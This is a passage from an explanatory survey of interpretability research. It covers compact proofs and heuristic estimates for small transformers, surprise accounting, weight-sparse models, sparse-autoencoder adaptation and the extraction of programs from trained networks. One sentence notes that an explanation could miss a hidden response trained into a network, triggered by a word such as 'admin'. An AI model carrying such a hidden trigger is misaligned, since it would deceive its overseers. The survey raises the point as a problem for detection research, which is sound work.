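For example, suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of up to 0.01 to a score. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and their total is usually around 0.1. But a proof that can't rule out that all the errors have the same sign has to allow for a total of 1.0. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the network is almost certainly right, but this proof can't show it.

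This happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the product with its main component causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix before multiplying, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established nothing about the network's accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks.

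### Proofs about a multi-layer perceptron

The max-of-K transformers contain no multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the component that is hardest to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, studies an MLP in a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had found that such transformers represent numbers as waves, and that in some of them the MLP doubles the waves' frequency. But researchers had checked the doubling only by running the MLP on every input. The paper explains how the neurons double the frequency.

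They found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, as in school calculus, and that each neuron supplies one rectangle. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

where the integral runs from −π to π, k is the frequency of a wave, c is a possible answer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own value of φ, and in the trained network the shift in its output is almost exactly twice the shift in its input, as the formula requires.

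This makes a short proof possible. Apart from a linear part that is handled separately, the curve's slope is never more than 2. The area of a rectangle 0.05 wide, with its height measured at the centre, therefore differs from the area under the curve by at most 2 × 0.025², or 0.00125. Adding up these limits takes one step per neuron and gives a bound that covers every input.

The network used four main frequencies. The proven limits on the error ranged from 48 to 70 per cent of the average area, while the actual errors were between 3 and 5 per cent. The limits are 11 to 16 times too large, partly because the proof ignores cancellation between overlaps and gaps in the rectangles. They apply to how well the neurons approximate the curve and don't measure how often the network adds correctly.

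Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were all below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of those frequencies. The median proven limit in these cases was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive limit.

Gross and colleagues conceded that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, but studying the MLP did lead to one. The doubling method gives weak scores for some pairs of inputs. At frequency 12, for instance, the scores for two numbers that differ by 32 shrink to 3 per cent of their full size. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a smaller wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer in these cases.

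### Presuming no structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, considers proofs too strict for large networks. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that the difficulty is proving a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although the digits look random and have no known reason to favour any one digit.

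ARC's alternative, the *heuristic explanation*, gives a best guess based on the assumption that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship. For the digits of π, the guess is one tenth. For the 100 small errors, it is a total of around 0.1. Unlike a proof's conclusion, the guess can change when someone finds more structure.

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied this to a max-of-K transformer with ten input numbers. There are about 5.5 × 10^17 possible inputs without repeated numbers, far too many to check. His method represents the distribution of each quantity in the network by ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution, and treats quantities as independent when combining them. It estimated that the network gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. On 100 copies of the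 network with random noise added to the weights, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

These estimates are much closer than the proven bounds but come with no guarantee. Hilton notes that interpretability researchers already reason this way when they assume that no unexamined neuron cancels the effect of the ones in their circuit. The backup heads in the John-and-Mary task show how this assumption can fail. A heuristic explanation could also miss a response to a word such as `admin` that was trained into the network. ARC hopes to deal with such hidden behaviours by searching for explanations while a network is training.

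### A Boolean circuit, measured in bits

To measure how much a heuristic explanation explains, ARC uses *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the total coincidence it relies on, measured in bits. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. The first corresponds roughly to a proof's length and the second to its tightness, but both surprises are in bits, so they can be added.

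Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The same eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates in a tree, and a final OR gate combines the two halves. Some of the wires pass through NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Hilton explains this in four stages:

1. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input. Each TRUE is worth 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 256.
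2. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. Noticing that the final gate is OR rather than AND costs 1 bit, but each TRUE is now worth only log2(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.
3. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. Noticing this costs 15 bits, one per pair. It means that the halves tend to disagree, and the probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125.
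4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this costs 7 bits, one per pair of gates. The bottom half is therefore the exact opposite of the top, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half is always true, so the output is always TRUE.

The probability in the third stage comes from correlations. Partner wires in the first layer always disagree, so their correlation is −1. The disagreement continues if the wires lead to gates of different types, and disappears on average if the gates are of the same type. Someone who hasn't yet looked at the gates considers these two cases equally likely, so the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. The final OR gate then outputs TRUE with a probability of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125.

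| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by only 0.08 bits, but the complete explanation depends on it. An automated search that accepted only clear improvements could therefore stop at 107.25 bits and never find the 23-bit explanation.

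Hilton can tell that 23 bits is probably the minimum because he built the circuit. He chose the top half at random, then made the bottom half its opposite and joined them with an OR gate, which fixed 23 choices that could otherwise have gone either way. In general, ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

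ARC applies the same test to lookup tables. If a network has memorised facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation as long as no other has a lower total surprise. A table of 10,000 randomly assigned home cities would pass, but a table of the Boolean circuit's 256 outputs would fail because its total surprise is 256 bits, compared with 23 bits for the best explanation.

### Objections to the bit counts

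The bit counts depend on a *reference class*, the set of circuits that might have occurred instead. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities and were equally likely. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take 4 bits. If nine tenths of gates were OR gates, it would take about 0.15 bits.

Hilton concedes that his choice was somewhat arbitrary, and in 2024 he described the problem as unresolved. ARC also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or use classes that don't correspond to precise probabilities, so much of the accounting remains ambiguous. Description length similarly depends on the choice of language. The problem is worse for a trained network than for this circuit, because nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization went into the network's weights.

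One reader thought surprise accounting sounded like the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Hilton agreed that the basic idea is the same but said the two solve different problems. MDL is used to choose a model for some data. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, the best choice is a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the original circuit is given, and the problem is to explain why it behaves that way.

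This reply is less convincing if the data are the circuit's gates and wires. A two-part code for those would also be shorter because the bottom half is the opposite of the top, but a pattern with no effect on the output would shorten it just as much. The code also counts patterns in the opposite direction from surprise accounting. The patterns in the third and fourth stages shorten a description of the circuit by 22 bits, minus the bits needed to state them, whereas surprise accounting adds 22 bits to the explanation because the patterns are unlikely coincidences.

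### AlgZoo

ARC has since tried these ideas on *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks that have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Here an explanation is a *mechanistic estimate*, a calculation of the network's loss or accuracy from its structure rather than from trial runs.

ARC still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network, but more often it compares an estimate's error with the amount of computing it takes. To be competitive, a mechanistic estimate must be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, an estimate from 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. Since one estimate can be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the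 network, for example with noise added to the weights.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully, and roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part, with no competitive estimate |

The second-largest of two numbers, x0 and x1, is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network chooses between them according to whether a0x0 − a1x1 is positive, where the coefficients a0 and a1 are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of the weights and 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in four of the regions. In the other two regions the coefficients are equal to within 1 part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits for each region. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly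 matches the optimization that went into the network. The calculation also gives the error rate of 1 in 13,000, which would take tens of thousands of samples to measure.

Checking every region in this way doesn't work for the 432-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC looked for features instead and worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't. After the inputs 1, 2 and 3, these two neurons hold about 2 and 1.

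ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, with an accuracy of 99 per cent. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many connections to separate in this way, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate that matched sampling on this network.

Such an estimate wouldn't have to be understandable to people. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The 23-bit explanation of the Boolean circuit is easy to follow, but an algorithm could produce an accurate estimate from thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a person.

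### Estimates for random networks

ARC's most successful estimates so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate an MLP's average output over random inputs by following the distribution of activations from layer to layer. They describe each distribution by its averages, its correlations and, with more computation, how it differs from a bell curve. In the simplest case, if a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output after ReLU can be calculated without running the network, and is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

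In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computing when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computing as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30 per cent, although that many samples would almost never include such an event.

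In 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve these estimates, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. A participant, jamesrahenry, reported that the first phase used networks with 32 layers and that methods using sampling beat methods based only on formulas.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling if researchers also know how training produced the network. They call this conjecture bold because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They haven't extended their method to trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably hard to interpret fully, and proposed matching sampling as a more practical target.

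## Three trade-offs between accuracy and understandability

If a network with a few hundred parameters is already hard to explain fully, researchers can instead train networks that are easier to explain, even if they perform worse. People often describe this as trading accuracy for understandability, but they use the same phrase for two other choices:

- *Capability against legibility* is a choice between networks. One network may predict text better, while another has a mechanism that is easier to read.
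- *Accuracy against length* is a choice between explanations of the same network. Adding the apostrophes to the account of the quotation-mark network makes it longer, but it then matches 100 outputs instead of 96.
- *Length against what a person can follow* is a choice between ways of expressing an explanation. A formula may be shorter than a paragraph with a worked example, but most people will find the paragraph easier to use.

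An engineer explaining an existing network can't choose how capable the network is, but still has to choose how long the explanation should be and how to express it.

### Capability against legibility

Gao and colleagues, whose quotation-mark circuit inspired the invented network, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

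In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao explains how setting most weights to zero differs from making activations sparse, as an SAE does. Each SAE feature is active only occasionally, but it may still interact with many others. Sparse weights guarantee that each part of the network has few connections.

To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark or tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the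 residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The search fixed all nodes outside the circuit at their average activations.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Like the invented network, it has a detector neuron and a type neuron, both in the first layer. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The head's query is practically constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type.

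The neurons and channels in this circuit have 41 edges, including the 9 that the circuit uses, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. A circuit that counts nested brackets would be much harder to find this way. Its main channels have 283 edges, and the parts they left out of their description have another 1,217.

Sparser models have smaller circuits but a higher loss. The models that can't improve on one of these measures without getting worse on the other form a *Pareto frontier*. Changing the number of nonzero weights moves a model along the frontier. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both loss and circuit size, which shifts the frontier.

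For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of 10 weights per neuron. With 2,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons, the same 10,000 weights average 5 per neuron, so there are fewer connections to explain for each neuron. The wider layer can also do everything the narrower one can, by leaving its extra neurons unused. It has more possible places for each connection, so specifying which weights are nonzero takes about 101,000 bits, compared with about 81,000 for the narrower layer. Training for longer, by contrast, reduced the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

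Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar capability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The scattered nonzero weights in a sparse model don't form such blocks. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work.

Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still describe as a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train leading models this way. They mainly aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which they hope would help develop a general theory of cognition.

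They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate each layer's activations between the two. On a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's type channel to look as it would on a single-quoted string, then translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from a four-layer model.

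### Single weights and vision models

The parts of a small circuit don't necessarily make sense. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They ablated one nonzero weight at a time, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from". They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its rule reliably worked on new text.

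| Model | Training text | Robustly interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | General text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity clearly helped, but at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. Weights with larger effects were more likely to have one, and roughly a quarter of those in the sparse models did. Drori has also argued that weight-sparse circuits may be unfaithful.

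In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found much less benefit in a vision transformer, a model that classifies images. Zhang removed 70 per cent of a trained model's weights and briefly retrained it, which reduced its accuracy from 83.7 to 80.4 per cent. Circuits for recognising single categories then had about 2.5 times fewer edges than in the dense model. But removing 70 per cent of the edges between a fixed set of nodes would leave 3.3 times fewer edges, so this reduction doesn't show that the circuits became simpler. They also used at least as large a share of the nodes as before.

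Other measures didn't improve systematically either. Neurons and SAE features were no more specific to one category, and maps of which pixels mattered were no more faithful overall.

Zhang's result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, because Zhang pruned a finished model and kept 30 per cent of its weights. A network that learned with dense connections may keep its tangled features after most of those connections are removed. The result shows that counting edges can make a network look easier to understand than it is.

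### Whether legibility has to cost capability

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and argues that this belief has led many researchers not to try building them.

The argument is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as a table of loan applicants' incomes and debts. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, most machine learning methods are about equally accurate on such tables. If so, a lender could use a short list of rules and lose little or no accuracy. Rudin and colleagues also argue that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes applications might still need a black box.

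Rudin's claim is about models that people can read directly, so it doesn't imply that a short explanation of an existing black box will be accurate. The survey warns that relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions can be dangerous.

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020), Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy studied when a trade-off arises between accuracy and interpretability. They treat interpretability as a constraint on which models a developer may choose, so they don't have to define it. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses this idea to state the condition for a trade-off, which is that none of the accurate models is interpretable. The size of the trade-off is then the accuracy that the developer gives up to use an interpretable model.

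Suppose a lender needs an error rate of at most 5 per cent. If the best readable list of rules has an error rate of 4.8 per cent, the lender can have both readability and the accuracy it needs. If the best readable list has an error rate of 9 per cent and the best model of any kind has 4 per cent, choosing the list over the model raises the error rate by 5 percentage points.

Restricting the choice to readable models can improve accuracy when data are scarce, because a smaller set of models leaves less room for overfitting. For example, if the best readable model has an error rate of 5 per cent and overfitting adds 1 percentage point, the total is 6 per cent. The best unrestricted model might have an error rate of 4 per cent, but if overfitting adds 3 points, the total is 7 per cent.

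Gao and colleagues measured how much capability language models lose when one method is used to make them easier to understand. Their results don't rule out an equally capable network that is easy to understand, because a better training method might find one.

Other researchers look for sparse structure in existing networks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* approximates a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. A row of new units sits between the two matrices, and each unit has few connections. For example, a unit with 5 inputs and 4 outputs has only 9 connections to examine.

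At matched losses, circuits made of these units generally needed fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder features. Fitting the matrices took less than 1 per cent as much data as training the transcoders. But replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small required fine-tuning the nonzero values, because the errors of the separate approximations can accumulate.

Even this may be unnecessary for some purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. On a subject-verb agreement test, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

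These methods leave the original network's capability untouched. If they go wrong, the cost is a less accurate explanation.

### Accuracy against length

Researchers usually show this trade-off for SAEs as a curve. They train SAEs with different numbers of active features (L0), insert each one into the network and plot the loss against L0. Suppose an SAE with an L0 of 20 raises the loss by 0.20 nats, and one with an L0 of 200 raises it by 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. But a new SAE with an L0 of 20 that raised the loss by only 0.10 would replace the first one on the curve. Proofs about networks have a similar trade-off between their length and the tightness of the bounds they establish.

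For circuits, the curve plots accuracy against the number of edges, and it depends on how good the search method is. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found circuits in vision transformers that were about 10 times sparser than equally accurate ones from the strongest competing method. Both methods searched the same networks, so the larger circuits contained many unnecessary edges.

A measured circuit size is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, because the search may miss a smaller one. If a search works better on one network than on another, the first network can look more legible even if it isn't. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by retuning their search for every combination of model and task.

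Researchers can also shorten a circuit by merging parts that do nearly the same thing. In the bracket-counting circuit, one attention layer mostly amplifies a signal from the previous layer. Gao and colleagues found that setting the amplified signal to zero raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 nats, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007 nats. They therefore left the amplifying layer out of the circuit. They warn that rescaling can hide cases where the merged parts also carry different information.

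### Adapting a network to its explanation

Most researchers try to get a better SAE curve by improving the SAE, but Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the language model. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 adaptation has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million in the matrix itself.

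The SAE and the original weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the added numbers, so that the model with the SAE inserted gives nearly the same probabilities as the original model.

On SAEs for Gemma 2, the method removed 30 to 55 per cent of the rise in loss, leaving a rise of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The percentage was highest for SAEs with few active features. The method helped even more when the researchers inserted several SAEs at once into Llama 3.1 8B.

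| SAEs inserted | Loss without adaptation | Loss with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

It is less clear which model the SAE then explains. In the Gemma experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, so on any given text the SAE's input, active features and errors are the same as before. The loss falls because the later layers compensate better for those errors, while the SAE describes the original activations no better than it did.

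Some of this compensation is harmless. If an SAE in the quotation-mark network halved the type neuron's activation, the later layers could learn to restore it by doubling it. But if the SAE left out the apostrophes, the later layers could only learn to make less confident predictions for double-quoted strings in general. That would lower the loss, but the explanation would still omit the apostrophes.

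If developers deploy the adapted model with the SAE in place, the later layers use the SAE's features, and any remaining rise in loss means the deployed model is less capable. If they deploy the original model, the adapted one is a different system, and its lower loss is weak evidence that the SAE explains the original. Bridges between sparse and dense models raise a similar problem, because the readable circuit belongs to the sparse model.

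### Length against what a person can follow

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. A more direct measure is *simulatability*, which is how well someone can use an explanation to predict what the network will do on new inputs.

They made such predictions with the bracket-counting circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and there are 8 tokens. A flat list has one opening bracket, so the average is 0.125 and the network writes one closing bracket. A nested list has two, so the average is 0.25 and the network writes two.

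A reader can predict two kinds of mistake from this account. If the nested list grows to 16 tokens, the average falls to 0.125 and the network should write too few brackets. If a code comment before a flat list contains an extra opening bracket, the average over 8 tokens rises to 0.25 and the network should write too many. The real network made both mistakes, even without pruning. Dense models of similar capability also made the mistake on long lists.

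This is good evidence that the explanation supports correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs. But the researchers who had found the circuit made the predictions themselves, so it doesn't show how well other readers would do.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested predictions on a much larger scale by running each rule as a short program. Suppose ablating a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004 nats, and restoring it only where its rule applies reduces the increase to 0.00004. The rule then recovers 90 per cent of the weight's effect. If restoring the weight everywhere else recovers 10 per cent, the rule's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without this limit, a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without identifying anything.

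Many rules passed only on the text the language model was given when it wrote them. For Pythia-70m, 12 per cent of weights passed on that text and 5 per cent on a new sample, but only 0.4 per cent passed the strictest test, which used ten further samples.

Rule length doesn't explain the difference between sparse and dense models. In every model, half of the rules were no longer than four lines, but those for dense models failed far more often. A rule can therefore be short and easy to read but useless for prediction.

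A longer explanation can be more informative than a shorter one. One neuron in the sparse code model seems to detect numbers, and a reader can grasp the short explanation "detects digits" at once. The neuron's nine input weights have separate rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. These rules describe the neuron more precisely, but a reader has to remember and combine them.

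Making a circuit smaller can make its parts harder to describe. In the bracket-counting circuit, for example, one node has different values outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list, so "on" and "off" aren't enough to describe it. Gao and colleagues tested how well their circuits worked when each node could take only two values. The results were noisy. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, but their circuits were larger.

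The results of the single-weight tests also depend on which language model writes the rules. Changing the rule writer changed the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points. Stronger rule writers found more successful rules, but the sparse models always did better than the dense ones. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "inside an open string". They describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. Because a computer applies the rules, a high score doesn't show that a person could use thousands of them together to predict the network.

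Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. They expect circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models to be extremely large, and think researchers may need automated tools to make sense of them.

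## Turning trained networks into short programs and rules

If researchers need automated tools to explain networks, those tools could write each explanation as a computer program. The program should be short enough to read and accurate enough to use in place of the network. For the network that closes quotation marks, three lines of Python are enough:

```
total = 1 if opening_mark == '"' else -1
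total = total - 0.4 * number_of_apostrophes
closing_mark = '"' if total > 0 else "'"
```

This program reproduces all 100 of the network's answers, including the 4 mistakes. A reader can run it on new strings, step through it with a debugger or prove things about it. The example is easy because we already know the mechanism, but getting such a program out of a trained network is difficult.

### Trees, automata and formulas

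In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed TREPAN, which turned trained networks into decision trees, series of questions that lead to an answer. TREPAN generated new inputs, recorded the network's answers and chose the questions that best separated inputs with different answers. For a loan decision, a question might be whether at least two of three conditions hold: the applicant earns over £30,000, has spent two years in the job and has never missed a payment. TREPAN used only the network's outputs, so the tree could give the same answers as the network but compute them differently.

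In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata from recurrent networks. A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of activations, called the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. A *finite automaton* also reads one item at a time, but it is always in one of a fixed number of states. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1. The researchers ran the network on certain strings to see whether it accepted them, built an automaton that gave the same results, and then used the network's hidden states to guide a search for strings on which the two differed.

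Miles Cranmer and colleagues (2020) extracted formulas with *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short equation that fits data. They trained networks in which simulated particles send each other messages, and fitted equations to the messages. They recovered known force laws this way and found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter. Their equations described internal parts of the networks as well as their outputs.

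### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, starts with examples of a task and produces Python code in four steps:

1. It trains networks of many sizes and looks for the smallest one that does the task perfectly on test data.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the outputs unchanged, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
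3. It collects the hidden states from many inputs and looks for a pattern. If they form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, each cluster can stand for a combination of bits. If they lie on a regular grid, each point can stand for one or more whole numbers. For example, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It lists the next state and the output for every combination of state and input, searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce this table, and puts them into a Python loop.

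In the network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states form four tight clusters, which stand for two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning pairs of bits to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With clearer variable names, the result is:

```
carry = 0
for c, d in zip(first, second):
    outputs.append(carry ^ c ^ d)
    carry = carry + c + d > 1
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The program does ordinary column addition. To add 3 and 3, which are both 11 in binary, it starts with the rightmost column, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. The next column gives 1 and carries 1, and the last gives 1. The answer is 110, or 6.

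The second step of MIPS simplifies the network's weights, which makes the resulting program much easier to read. In one task, the network adds the last five numbers in a list. With the simplification, the program stores those five numbers in five variables and adds them. Without it, the variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and the program updates them with formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. Both programs are correct and have about the same number of lines, but only the first is easy to understand.

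MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given example inputs and outputs and three attempts to write a program, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it isn't evidence about current language models.

Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so all 30 failures happened during extraction. On some tasks, the hidden states were too noisy or distorted. A few wrong entries in the table are enough to make the search for a formula fail, even when a person could guess the formula from the table. On others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate states.

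A program passes this test if it does the task perfectly. The network also does the task perfectly, so a passing program matches it on the test data. But passing doesn't show that the program describes the network's mechanism, because GPT-4's programs also pass and GPT-4 never saw the network. Michaud and colleagues also used a software verification tool to prove that their addition program works for all binary numbers. This proof applies to the network only as far as the network matches the program.

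### Transformers that are programs from the start

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid the extraction problem by training transformers that can only compute readable programs. Each variable has its own section of the residual stream, so components can't mix their outputs. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. The head matches each value of the query variable to one value of the key variable, and it attends to only one position. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) are lookup tables.

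Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so the network keeps a probability for each option, and training gradually makes the choices more definite. The researchers then fix the most likely options and convert the network to Python automatically.

One such network learned to complete sequences of letters and numbers from examples in its input. The first head copies each token to the next position. The second finds a number that followed an earlier occurrence of the current letter. Given "a 3 b 1 a", it finds the 3, because the token before it was "a". Readers can see this mechanism, called an induction head, in the code.

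The Python program computes the same function as the transformer, so it is accurate and faithful by construction. Friedman and colleagues report that their networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting and short-text classification, though the all-or-nothing choices made training harder. The programs can be long. A head that reads variables with 100 possible values can have 100 rules, so a network with 24 such heads could have 2,400.

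*Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts programs from a purpose-built network, the Discrete Transformer. But neither approach explains a network already trained in the usual way.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) does the reverse of extracting programs from networks: it compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers can use it to test interpretability methods on networks whose program they know. Several methods have recovered the programs from compiled networks, but trained networks may not mirror the structure of a program as compiled ones do.

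### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers that use the GPT-2 architecture and were trained in the standard way. They translate the network into a program that computes the same thing, then delete and simplify as much of the program as they can.

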